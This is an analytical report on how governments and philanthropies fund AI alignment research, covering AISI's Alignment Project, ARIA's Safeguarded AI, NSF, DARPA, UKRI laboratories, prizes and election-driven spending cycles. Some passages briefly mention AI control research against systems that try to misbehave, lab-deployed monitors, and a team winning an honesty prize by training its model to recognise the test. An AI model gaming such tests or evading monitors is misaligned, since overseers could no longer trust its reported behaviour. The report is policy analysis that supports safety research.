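At AISI's webinar in August 2025, an applicant asked how a university could recruit anyone in time, since hiring would use up part of an already short project. AISI answered that applicants could include recruitment in their timetables and that it would not reject a strong proposal only because the team needed to hire.

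Other terms also favoured existing teams. The money could support doctoral students while they worked on the project, but AISI did not intend it to cover a four-year doctorate. AISI would not pay for training, or for equipment meant mainly for use after the project. If the lead researcher moved to another university, the funding agreement would end. If a team could not finish, the funders would review the case and might ask for some of the money back.

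A six-month award can still be useful for basic research. A mathematician with a promising idea might use the money to pay for time away from teaching, and a small experiment might show whether a larger one is worth doing. Such a short award is much less useful for bringing people into the field, which is a serious limitation if researchers are scarcer than money, as Coefficient Giving's experience suggests. The longer awards were better suited to hiring, and at up to two years they could support a postdoctoral researcher, though not a whole doctorate.

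### What the Alignment Project funded

In its award announcement, the AI Security Institute highlighted three of the 60 projects to show the portfolio's range. Two are basic research, and the third combines basic questions with an attempt to build a particular system.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a team that is applying mechanism design and information design to AI. Mechanism design is the study of which rules produce a good result when participants have their own aims and know things that the rule-maker does not. Information design is the study of what participants should be allowed to know. The standard example of mechanism design is an auction, where a seller who cannot see how much each bidder would pay can still choose rules that encourage honest bids. An AI developer faces a similar problem if it cannot directly observe what a system is trying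 to do.

One part of the project models how an AI system's behaviour adapts to users' preferences over time, and the trade-offs this creates. Another studies "memory design". Developers can build an AI system that deliberately forgets, which people cannot do on command. A tester could then, for example, put the same system through many versions of a test without it learning from the earlier ones. The team wants a general theory of when to let AI systems remember.

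Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal numbers during training until it performs well. Many settings of those numbers can give good results on the training data, and researchers find it hard to predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach. This matters for alignment because two models may pass the same tests but behave differently later.

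Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca designed an alternative training method called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. In principle, researchers could use that distribution to predict which solutions training is likely to find, and then change those probabilities. The team will test the method at a meaningful scale and study whether it can steer training towards complex, aligned solutions when simpler, misaligned ones are available.

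The project also has clear potential to advance AI capabilities. The team will test whether a change to the attention blocks of a transformer, the usual design for language models, makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, any AI developer could use the change, including one with no interest in the alignment results. The relative size of the alignment and capability benefits is hard to know before the team runs the experiments.

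In the third project, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One component tracks the source and trustworthiness of web data so that the model can separate fact from opinion. The system also has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. These two components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The team trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it pursues its own goals.

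Studying whether such a checker stays reliable is basic research with many possible uses, while building Scientist AI itself is closer to experimental development. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which guides its research focus. AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of assessment, and nothing indicates that he took part in the decision on LawZero. Because the field is so small, a fund with leading researchers as advisers will probably receive applications from some of their organisations.

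AISI picked these examples for display, so they do not establish how much of the £27 million goes to basic research. The wider portfolio sounds fairly theoretical, though. OpenAI says the topics include computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science, information theory and cryptography.

### How much was public money, and was it all awarded?

Neither the launch announcement nor the awards announcement gives the British government's share of the £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, which leaves about £21 million from all the other backers, so British public money cannot account for much more than that.

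The true figure is probably lower. AISI announced the extra £12 million in February together with the new partners. If they supplied all of it, any British public money was part of the original £15 million, which also included contributions from Canada, companies and philanthropists. If the £15 million also counted AWS's credits at their full value of £5 million, British public money made up no more than about £10 million of it. British taxpayers therefore probably supplied less than £15 million, or at most a little over half of the total. They also pay for the AISI staff who advised applicants and manage the grants, a cost that the total may well leave out.

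Official descriptions of the £27 million have changed. In February 2026 the UK government said the money was "now available" and that it was backing some 60 projects. In March the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in a written answer, copied in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the consortium was "distributing up to £27m". By mid-August, the UK AI Security Institute was saying that the first round had "awarded" over £27 million to over 60 projects.

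The latest statement is also the clearest, so the fund has probably awarded the whole sum, though it may not have paid all of it yet. Because payments come in arrears, a two-year project that started in early 2026 would still be receiving money in early 2028. The total may include computing credits as well as cash.

### The second round

In February 2026 the government said that a second round would open that summer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated the plan when it announced the awards, and in mid-March its research priorities page still listed applications as reopening in the summer.

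By mid-August the UK AI Security Institute had changed its plan, telling researchers that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to run further academic grant programmes. It gave no reason, and no available source links the decision to Britain's change of prime minister in July.

The changed description of the £27 million implies that a second round of similar size would need backers to commit more money. Either AISI originally meant to keep part of the sum for the second round and the first has now used that part, or the first was always going to use the whole sum and the second depended on new contributions from the start.

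The change is hardest on applicants who narrowly missed out. AISI had told them they could revise their proposals and apply in future rounds. Forty-one teams had spent weeks developing full applications with AISI's help but received nothing. If the rejected proposals had cost the same on average as the successful ones, funding them all would have cost about £18 million more. Some were presumably not good enough, but others may have been ready to start.

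AISI has not abandoned grants, and its next academic programme could be larger or better suited to basic research. Because that programme is described as academic, start-ups and independent teams may no longer be able to apply. Spending on the first 60 projects will decline gradually as they finish. A missing round may therefore not show up in the accounts until 2027, although researchers deciding whether to enter the field can already see the gap.

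### AISI's earlier grants

AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, was entirely British and instead supported work on how to protect society and critical infrastructure from the risks of AI systems already coming into use. AISI ran it with two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK. The scheme offered seed grants of £200,000 for 12 months, according to *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge.

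The UK government announced the scheme at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and applications opened that October. The government's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024) allowed researchers from any field to apply if they were based in Britain and had a host organisation, such as a university, business, charity or public body. Their teams could include people abroad. AISI wanted the projects to have a practical effect and arranged regular meetings to build a community of researchers.

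The government announced an £8.5 million grant programme to run in phases. The first phase funded 20 projects for up to £4 million in total, which would have left more money for the second. In mid-2025 the UK AI Security Institute described only those 20 projects and a closed application window, and in August it encouraged unsuccessful "Phase 1" applicants to try the Alignment Project instead. A second phase does not appear to have opened. The Alignment Project does not fully replace it, because a study of how AI failures could spread through financial markets, for example, might be valuable but contribute nothing to alignment.

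The British government's Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025 with £5 million. It offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and non-profits anywhere in the world, and applicants did not need a British partner. AISI asked for work on four security challenges, including misuse and the failure of safeguards, but was open to other ideas related to safe AI development.

Applicants submitted a short expression of interest, then a full application written with an AISI research sponsor, and then received a decision. AISI expected this to take about eight to ten weeks, which is quick for a research grant. The Alignment Project later used a similar process. Since AISI also asked for a clear path to impact, the fund probably best suited teams with a well-defined problem and a method they could start using at once. By August 2025, AISI had turned down some applicants and pointed them,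 too, towards the Alignment Project.

Both earlier schemes capped funding at £200,000 per project. The Alignment Project's limit was five times as high, so it could support much larger teams and experiments. In principle, it shifted AISI's grants substantially towards basic research. It also moved AISI from schemes funded by the British state to one that relied heavily on outside backers.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in the United States

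NSF had already tried a joint fund in 2023, when it announced Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme with Open Philanthropy and its close partner, the foundation Good Ventures. Learning-enabled systems, which can include chatbots, robots and self-driving cars, get some of their behaviour from machine learning. NSF asked for foundational research on how to design them so that people could be highly confident they were safe.

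This definition covers alignment and much else. For example, a mathematical guarantee that a drone will stay inside its permitted airspace would qualify, even if it had no bearing on language models that deceive their users. American universities and non-profits could apply, and outside experts reviewed the proposals under NSF's usual process. In autumn 2023, NSF announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, to about a dozen projects on subjects ranging from the theory of generative AI safety to machine learning in power systems.

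These grants were around $1 million each, larger on average than the Alignment Project's. They also ran for several years, as NSF research grants usually do, long enough to take on a doctoral student. The programme shows that joint public and philanthropic funding can support longer projects.

The call had two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, and NSF does not appear to have opened a third round. NSF had planned only two, so the programme seems to have ended on schedule. This may make little difference to a researcher without a grant. NSF's general computer science programmes can still fund safety work, but applicants there compete with proposals on every other topic in the field.

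### Canada's programme

The Canadian government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years. Part of that money pays for a research programme at CIFAR, where researchers propose their own projects. The institute also carries out research that the government directs. CIFAR's early "catalyst" grants were worth about C$100,000 for one year, enough to explore an idea or partly fund a small team. CIFAR has also supported larger groups working on practical problems, such as AI-generated evidence in court.

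Canada took part in the Alignment Project through the same programme. Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang were among four Canadian researchers chosen, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta research institute where both are fellows. Their two projects aim to make advanced AI more trustworthy and secure. If the four shared the full $1 million that CIFAR announced, each would receive $250,000 on average.

The five-year budget is an advantage over a scheme that must find new backers for each round. However, it does not give researchers on one-year catalyst grants five years of security. CIFAR can offer them continuity only if it renews successful projects or gives longer awards.

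### The programmes compared

| Programme | Who pays | Total | Grant size and length | Who may apply | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | UK government | Up to £4 million for the first phase | Up to £200,000 for 12 months | Researchers based in the UK with a host organisation | 20 projects; no sign of a second phase |
| Challenge Fund | UK government | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | Universities and non-profits worldwide | AISI sent unsuccessful applicants to the Alignment Project |
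| Alignment Project | UK, Canadian and Australian public bodies, companies, philanthropists and investors | Over £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million; 4–6 months recommended for AISI's own grants, 6–24 months in general | Universities, non-profits and companies worldwide | Over 60 projects; a similar programme unlikely in 2026 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | $20 million planned | Around $1 million on average in the first round, over several years | US universities and non-profits | Two planned rounds; apparently no third |
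| Canadian AI Safety Institute programme at CIFAR | Canadian government | Part of C$50 million over five years | About C$100,000 for one year for early catalyst grants | Researchers in Canada | Four Canadian researchers funded through the Alignment Project |

### What pooling gains and what it puts at risk

A joint fund's main advantage is that one selection process can serve many funders. The Australian institute did not have to advertise its own scheme, and OpenAI could add money after AISI had found and vetted the proposals. At the fund's average award, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, and the extra £12 million for about 27 more without a new call for applications.

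Different backers can also pay for different things. A philanthropist may be able to support a two-year project when a government department can fund only six months, and an investor can back a start-up that could not take a large public grant. AWS supplied computing credits that a university might have struggled to buy.

The Alignment Project's headline total combines funds that can carry different conditions. Canadian money went to researchers in Canada. Backers may use their own contracts, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) warned applicants that publication rules could also differ. If a private backer restricts publication, some of the public benefit is lost. AISI lets researchers keep ownership of what they develop, but the project gets a permanent right to use it free of charge. This gives the funders access to the results but does not guarantee that the public can read them.

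Money from AI companies could also weaken a programme's independence, even if the companies take no part in selecting proposals. Organisers who want a company to contribute again might hesitate to fund a team whose work would embarrass it. OpenAI says that its grant does not influence the selection process, and Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer the grant, which is a sensible safeguard. None of the available evidence suggests that organisers have favoured a company's interests in this way in the Alignment Project, and the risk would be smaller if the public contribution were large enough to sustain the next round alone.

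Pooling can also increase the effect of a government's own decisions. Suppose a public body and private donors each put £12 million into a fund, and the donors promise to match public money pound for pound. A £3 million public cut would cost researchers £6 million. If the donors instead replaced the missing £3 million, researchers would lose nothing, but that £3 million of public money would not have increased the total funding. The Alignment Project's announcements do not mention a matching rule, so its backers' response to a British cut is hard to predict. AISI can promise another round of the same size only if those backers agree to pay again or the government covers their share.

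## Government institutes, research agencies, staged laboratories and prizes

Besides running open grant calls, a government can support alignment research by employing researchers itself, giving an expert manager a budget, founding a laboratory in stages, or paying only for results. The choice affects who picks the problem, when the government commits its money, and who bears the loss if the research fails. It matters most for basic research, because nobody can specify in advance what the work will deliver.

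### AISI as an employer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its several research groups include an alignment team. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so ministers set its overall direction, but its research leaders choose most of the problems. AISI pays its staff whether or not an idea works, so taxpayers bear the risk of failure.

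Employing researchers directly suits work with no fixed deliverable. An employee can drop a bad idea one week and start on a better one the next, without asking a funder to amend a grant. But managers can just as easily move the employee to something more urgent.

Geoffrey Irving's time at AISI illustrates both points. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and DeepMind, as he recounts in *Why I joined AISI*, before becoming a research director at the institute in April 2024 and later its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote as he prepared to leave, he estimates that about 80% of his technical advice was at first on safety cases (structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use). By the end, he spent about 20% on alignment and the other 80% on work across most of AISI's research teams. Irving enjoyed the variety, but the institute had few people better qualified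 to work on alignment.

The kind of risk also affects what a government institute can usefully do. Irving explains that AI developers broadly agree on how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon, and have built safeguards that AISI can try to break. When AISI started research on AI control, which aims to keep a system safe even if it tries to misbehave, no developer had any defences, so AISI's researchers had to invent them as well as the attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors for this purpose. Irving calls alignment "subtler still". An institute that must show ministers results will find it easier to do so by breaking safeguards than by proving theorems.

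AISI has priority access to leading models, which few universities can offer. Irving says some research is still easiest inside a company, especially work that requires training at full scale or full access to the internals of the most capable models. When he left DeepMind, he thought this covered most of the safety research he would have wanted to do. He now thinks he was wrong, and that company safety teams explore a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. Theorists lose the least by working elsewhere, since they don't need model weights to prove what a weak judge can check.

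AISI pays well for the public sector. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, made up of a civil service salary and a technical allowance. AI companies pay senior researchers far more, and some non-profits, such as Resolution, can now outbid the government.

When Irving left AISI, he gave family reasons for moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he planned to start a non-profit for alignment research. He called AISI his favourite job so far and will continue to advise it, so his own departure is poor evidence that it treats its researchers badly. He also said that bureaucratic friction had decreased in many ways because good results had earned the institute more freedom.

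The research may not suffer much either if Irving does it elsewhere, but the government loses an in-house expert whom ministers can consult when they need to. In his first few days at AISI, officials asked him to check the technical details of the commitments that AI companies were about to make at the Seoul summit. A grant to a university does not provide that kind of ready access.

### Safeguarded AI

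ARIA, one of the British public bodies behind the Alignment Project, follows the model of DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research. ARIA gives a programme director a budget and wide freedom to decide which teams to fund and when to stop funding them. It commits money to each team by contract and accepts that some teams will fail.

ARIA's main safety programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Transformer pointed out in 2025 that it was far larger than the Alignment Project was at launch. The first programme director, David "davidad" Dalrymple, wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA's original *Safeguarded AI* thesis compared these guarantees with the engineering safety measures that people expect of critical infrastructure. Dalrymple hoped a successful demonstration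 would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", systems that check its output before anyone relies on it.

The programme depends on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design meets a stated specification. For a power grid, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid.
2. They specify what the grid must not do, for instance by setting an upper limit on the probability of a blackout.
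3. An AI system designs a controller and produces a certificate, a mathematical object that can exist only if the controller meets the specification.
4. A small, trusted program checks the certificate.

A certificate may be extremely hard to find but is much easier to check, so people need not trust the AI system that found it. Alignment theorists hope that a weak judge can similarly check a stronger system's arguments.

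The guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification. If the engineers forget that a heatwave can disable several power lines at once, the proof will be correct but there may still be a blackout. Nora Ammann accepts this in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. She argues that as AI systems take over writing proofs, people will need to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions.

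The original programme had three parts: a mathematical toolkit, machine learning to train AI systems to use it, and applications. Dalrymple set aside £18 million, about 30% of the total budget, for the machine learning part. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) invited teams to apply by 1 October 2025 to do this work until the end of 2027.

ARIA abandoned the competition close to the deadline. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview published by ARIA, Dalrymple said that AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought companies would soon produce most of the abilities he had planned to pay for. He told two colleagues that ARIA would probably choose nobody. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call, and ARIA put the £18 million into the toolkit.

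ARIA then dropped a planned second phase of work on applications such as energy and supply chains, and made cybersecurity the main focus. It let existing projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, a funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 sought some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

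Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore puts more effort into making society resilient to powerful AI than into persuading governments to restrict how companies release it.

Dalrymple had in effect concluded that the £18 million would no longer achieve much that wouldn't happen without it. A conventional grant committee would probably have completed the competition, and might have spent two years paying for something that AI companies were about to produce anyway. But ARIA's flexibility also had drawbacks for outsiders. Teams that had prepared applications got nothing for that work, and those working on energy or supply chains lost a second phase they might have been counting on.

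The changes also gave the programme more money for tools, including theory, but moved its applications towards protecting software from attackers, which is often not alignment research. The theoretical strand remains unusually open-ended. ARIA has funded Vanessa Kosoy's work on a learning theory of AI safety, and two independent researchers working on category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. Few government schemes would fund someone with no university post to study "philosophical applied category theory". By May 2026, however, ARIA had allocated all the money for tools, and only applications had funds left.

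ARIA's own staff redirected Safeguarded AI for technical reasons, which they explained publicly. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, a government-backed AI research charity, also had to adapt to a new direction, but a minister chose it. In 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, demanded that the institute concentrate on defence and security and said the government might review its long-term funding, according to The Independent. Staff complained to regulators that the institute might collapse, and its chief executive later stepped down.

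### DARPA and the AI Action Plan

DARPA hires programme managers for a few years at a time. They usually divide a programme into phases and set tests that teams must pass to continue. In the HACMS programme, one of DARPA's best-known successes, researchers used formal verification to protect software from hackers. Verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on a helicopter and other real vehicles. Kathleen Fisher, who led the programme, is now ARIA's chief executive. HACMS also showed the method's main limitation, that the effort of proving software correct grows quickly with the software's size. Ammann hopes AI can overcome this limitation.

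DARPA has also funded research on AI itself. Its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, tried to make machine-learning systems give reasons users could understand. Another programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, developed defences against inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a model. This is mainly security research. AI Quantified, announced in 2024, is closer to basic research because it studies whether mathematics can guarantee what an AI system will be able to do.

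*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended that DARPA, with US CAISI and NSF, start a programme on interpretability, control and robustness. It also recommended giving these subjects priority in the next national strategy for AI research, and proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws. Britain launched the Alignment Project a week later, and Transformer saw the two announcements as a sign that governments now regarded alignment as a legitimate and urgent problem.

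The plan did not authorise or appropriate any money, or say how much to spend. It is unclear how much research it has led to. DARPA had already started AI Quantified and SABER (which tests military AI systems by attacking them), so the budgets of these two programmes are not evidence that the plan led to new spending.

DARPA's method works best when a manager can design a good test. After 18 months of research, a manager can fairly easily test whether a sticker on a road sign still fools an image classifier, but there is no obvious test for progress on why neural networks learn goals that their trainers did not intend. A manager could still fund such work and judge it by reading the papers, but would have less protection against a team that always seems close to a breakthrough.

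### UKRI's two laboratories

UKRI has tried a different balance between freedom and control. In March 2026, DSIT's press release *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane* promised up to £40 million over six years for "blue sky" AI research at one new laboratory. In June, UKRI announced two laboratories with up to £60 million between them. If they split the money equally, each will get at most £30 million, a quarter less than the single laboratory could have received.

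University College London leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab, and Oxford leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery (BOLD) Lab. Each gets about £8 million at first. The other £44 million, nearly three-quarters of the total, depends on an assessment in autumn 2026. UKRI had apparently not announced a result by early October. It originally planned to decide by the start of February 2027.

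The staging was partly a result of haste. UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment Form* (2026) explains that officials wanted the grant to start on 1 May 2026 and had to work "at pace". Because a review would follow, they could use a simpler application at the start. Universities had about four weeks to apply and described their vision and approach in four pages. It was sensible not to commit the whole sum after such a quick competition.

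UKRI timed the review so that staff on fixed-term contracts would have at least six months' notice of whether their funding would continue. Doctoral students are better protected, because each laboratory's initial £8 million includes about £2 million for at least ten students, and that grant lasts six years whatever the outcome of the review.

Under UKRI's funding call, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, the winner would submit a full proposal about six months after starting. UKRI announced two winners on 23 June, more than seven weeks after the planned start date. Even if the laboratories started in May, before the announcement, they will have had little time to recruit staff, and less to produce findings, before an autumn assessment.

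The assessors may not expect discoveries. UKRI planned to judge vision and leadership at the first stage, then examine partnerships and responsible research in more depth at the second. It is much fairer to ask a new laboratory for a good plan after six months than for a good result. But assessing partnerships could also influence the research, because a director who needs partners by the autumn has a reason to favour projects that partners like. UKRI expects the laboratories to attract substantial outside money or resources and, where possible, to turn their findings into products. Lendable and the entertainment company Iconic are already paying for postgraduate posts at BOLD, according to the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call*.

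The researchers choose the problems within those limits. UKRI set no priorities except that the work should be new, fundamental and different from what company laboratories emphasise. Those conditions are nearly ideal for alignment theory, but they don't require the funded laboratories to work on it.

UKRI has not reserved any of the £60 million for safety, and neither laboratory has published how much of its work concerns it. SOFAIR is developing an open-source model that handles several types of data, to use as a testbed, according to the University of Oxford. Its researchers want AI that gives fewer inaccurate answers, and the University of Edinburgh's *School of Informatics researchers part of new research lab* lists reliability and transparency among SOFAIR's aims. BOLD will study new learning algorithms, robots and "human-centred" AI. The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK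 AI research lab* promises systems that can "operate safely and effectively in the real world".

Some of this could turn out to be good oriented basic research on alignment, and a new type of model whose reasoning people could follow would be a major contribution. But counting the £60 million as safety funding would be misleading, because most of the stated aims are to make AI cheaper, more capable and less dependent on large technology companies. If BOLD finds a way to train powerful systems without vast data centres, that would be a large capability spillover, and it might make powerful AI harder to supervise because many more people could build it.

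### Prizes and advance purchases

Because officials pay a prize only for success, they do not have to guess which team is best, but they must still choose the problem and promise the money at the start.

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in software, and the winner received $4 million. This was useful security research with a clear measure of success, because DARPA had planted flaws in the software beforehand and the judges could count how many each system found.

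Alignment theory seldom has a clear test for whether a problem has been solved. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, offered prizes for ideas on how to get an AI system to report what it knows, even when a false answer would look just as good to the people training it. The centre paid more than $250,000 for a few dozen promising proposals, but none solved the problem. The money was probably well spent as a way to find ideas and talented people. The contest worked more like a set of small grants paid after the work was done than a conventional prize, because the judges had to decide which partial answers deserved a reward.

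The sponsor of a prize for a complete solution has to define success before anyone knows what the solution looks like. If the government offers £1 million to the first team whose model scores 99% on a test of honesty, a team might win by training its model to recognise the test. If the rules demand a mathematical proof about one method, a researcher who discovers that the method can never work gets nothing, even though that discovery could be the most valuable result of the competition. The sponsor can let the judges reward such a discovery, but competitors then have to risk years of work without knowing what the judges will decide.

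An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist. In 2009, for example, a group of donors committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries at a price fixed in advance. A government could promise to buy software that reliably detects when an AI agent is deceiving its user. Companies would bear the risk of developing the software and, unlike most prizewinners, could go on selling it. But the government would have to specify what the software must do, so the commitment favours development over theory. A research contract avoids this problem by paying for the attempt, but leaves the government bearing the risk.

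### Computing time and tax relief

UKRI offered its original laboratory two million hours a year on the national AI Research Resource's GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Computer Weekly's *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* values the two laboratories' access at tens of millions of pounds. In the United States, NSF launched the National AI Research Resource pilot in January 2024 and made safe and trustworthy AI the subject of the pilot's first call.

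Researchers choose how to use their computing hours, and if an experiment fails, the state has lost only some machine time. But UKRI can reschedule the hours if the government needs the machines for something else, such as a national crisis, although it promises notice and help with rebooking. Computing time also does not cover researchers' living costs. It has traditionally been little use to theorists, but that could change if AI systems can do much of the mathematics, as Resolution is betting.

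Tax relief gives the government the least control. Since April 2024 the main British scheme has given companies a taxable credit of 20% of their qualifying research costs, worth about 15% to a company that pays the full rate of corporation tax. Qualifying work has to seek an advance in science or technology and address a real uncertainty. A company could claim for alignment theory, because pure mathematics has counted since 2023, but it could also claim for making its chatbot faster. The company bears most of the cost of failure, so it will seldom choose work that only benefits others. Universities and charities, which do much of the theoretical research, cannot claim the credit.

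Relief has the advantage of being steady, because a company can claim it every year without entering a competition. But it mostly subsidizes research that suits the company.

### Spending £10 million on one question

Suppose a government has £10 million to find out when a weak judge can reliably check a stronger system's arguments. The sum is realistic, since UKRI recently offered up to £10 million over two years for speculative research on explainability. UKRI hopes to follow that pilot with other calls, "subject to budgets".

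The table below assumes a government researcher costs £200,000 a year, including overheads, and a GPU hour costs £2. The laboratory follows the proportions of UKRI's scheme.

| Instrument | What the £10 million buys | When the government commits it | Who bears the loss if nobody finds an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Ten researchers for five years | Year by year, through salaries | The government |
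| Programme manager | Ten teams at £300,000 each, then £7 million for the best approaches | Contract by contract | Mostly the government |
| Staged laboratory | £2.7 million at first, including about three doctoral students, then £7.3 million | At the start and after a review | The government and the host university |
| Prize | One proof that meets the published rules | At the start, but it pays only for success | The competitors |
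| Advance purchase | 100 licences, at £100,000 each, for a tool that checks AI systems' arguments | At the start, but it pays only on delivery | The developers |
| Computing time | Five million GPU hours | When it allocates the hours | The government, and whoever pays the researchers |
| Tax relief | 15% of £67 million of company research on any qualifying subject | As companies claim | Mostly the companies |

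The tax relief would fund very little research on the question. If 1% of the companies' research were on alignment theory, only £100,000 of the subsidy would support it, and probably very little of that would go to work on weak judges. The advance purchase would attract engineers, who might build a useful tool without finding out when it can be trusted. Five million GPU hours would be enough for a great many experiments in which models argue in front of a weaker judge. Those experiments might suggest a theorem, but the researcher who proves it would need separate funding.

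The government keeps its £10 million if nobody wins the prize, but university teams would need grants before they could compete. A team that thinks it has a 5% chance of winning has expected winnings of £500,000, which might justify two years' work by a small group, but its university cannot pay salaries from money it will probably never receive. The government would also have to specify how weak the judge is, what the stronger system may do and how often the judge may be wrong. Working out how to specify these things is much of the research.

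That leaves the institute, the programme manager and the laboratory as serious options. The best choice depends on what the government fears most. If it worries that AI progress will make the question obsolete, it should prefer a manager who can stop the work, as ARIA did. If it worries that too few people can work on the question, the laboratory is the only option that automatically trains more, though only three students. An institute could start soonest if it already had the staff, and its ten researchers could change their approach at any time. Officials would also call them first when a new model caused alarm.

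If somebody proved after three years that no judge of this kind can be reliable, an institute could publish the proof and move its staff to another approach. A good programme manager would move the remaining money too. A laboratory might find it harder to switch if its review was still to come and its whole plan assumed that such a judge could be reliable.

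## Elections and changes of government

A new laboratory may need six years of public money, and an institute has to pay salaries every year, so both depend on politicians who will face voters in the meantime. A common worry is that those politicians will neglect slow research. Applied to alignment, the argument has four premises:

1. Voters reward a government for results they can see before the next election.
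2. Basic alignment research produces few such results.
3. Ministers can move money from this research to things that voters notice.
4. Moving it gains them enough votes to be worthwhile.

If all four are true, governments will spend less on basic alignment research than its long-term value justifies.

The second premise is hard to dispute. A theorem about weak judges gives a minister nothing to open or hand out, and if it prevents an accident ten years later, nobody will notice. The third premise is only partly true. Ministers can easily change their plans for future years, but a university that has signed a six-year grant for doctoral students is fairly safe.

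The fourth premise looks weak for a field this small. AISI costs roughly £60 million a year, or about £1.25 per registered British voter, so closing it would not pay for a noticeable tax cut. But few voters would object to its closure, so a minister who needed savings for another reason would risk little.

The conclusion that governments underfund alignment research could mean that they always spend too little, or that their spending dips as an election approaches and recovers afterwards. Most of the economic evidence concerns such cycles. A government that underfunded research by the same amount every year would show no cycle, so this evidence cannot settle whether there is a permanent shortfall.

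### Why elections might change spending

In *The Political Business Cycle* (1975), the economist William Nordhaus assumed that voters judge a government mainly on recent unemployment and inflation, and that their memories fade. A government that wants to win will therefore reduce unemployment before the election. The resulting inflation comes later, and the government deals with it early in the next term, when voters still have time to forget. Nordhaus looked for this pattern in nine democracies between 1947 and 1972. He found that it was marked in Germany, New Zealand and the United States, modest in France and Sweden, and barely present in Australia, Canada, Japan and Britain.

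Kenneth Rogoff's *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles* (1990) explains how a budget cycle could survive even if voters learn to expect it. In his model, voters cannot directly observe how competent a government is. They can see some of what it provides before the election, but they see the results of investment only afterward.

Suppose a government raises £100 million in tax and normally spends £80 million on visible services and £20 million on investment. A competent government gets £110 million worth of output from the same tax, so it could provide £90 million of visible services and still invest £20 million. But an incompetent government could match those services by cutting its investment to £10 million. If the competent government instead provides £101 million of visible services, the incompetent one cannot match it even by investing nothing. This proves the first government's competence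 but leaves it only £9 million to invest.

In Rogoff's model, the better governments are therefore the ones that neglect investment before elections. Voters benefit by learning which kind of government they have. Rogoff warned that rules against pre-election spending might do harm by hiding this information or pushing politicians towards more wasteful ways of impressing voters.

Basic research is an extreme case of the kind of investment Rogoff describes, since its results may not appear until several elections later. His model predicts that its funding will suffer most when a government needs to show voters that it is competent.

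### What the cross-country studies found

There is evidence of election cycles in total spending, but the effect varies between countries. Min Shi and Jakob Svensson (2006) studied 85 countries from 1975 to 1995 and found that government deficits rose by almost 1% of GDP in election years, with larger effects in developing countries. Adi Brender and Allan Drazen (2005) studied 68 democracies from 1960 to 2001 and found that the effect came from countries holding their first few elections after becoming democratic, with no cycle in deficits in established democracies.

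One reason may be that voters don't reward deficits. Brender and Drazen (2008) found no evidence in 74 countries that deficits help governments win re-election. In developed countries and older democracies, deficits in election years made re-election less likely.

Published studies probably exaggerate how much leaders manipulate budgets before elections. Pierre Mandon and Antoine Cazals (2019) combined over 1,000 estimates from 46 studies and concluded that leaders do this, but less than the literature suggests.

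The mix of spending matters more for alignment research, and in established democracies it does seem to follow an electoral cycle. Margarita Katsimi and Vassilis Sarantides (2012) examined 19 rich OECD countries between 1972 and 1999 and found that elections shifted spending from capital to day-to-day items, as Rogoff's theory predicts. However, this result does not fully apply to research, because national accounts in those years generally treated research as day-to-day spending and only later reclassified it as investment. The capital spending that fell was mostly on things like roads and buildings.

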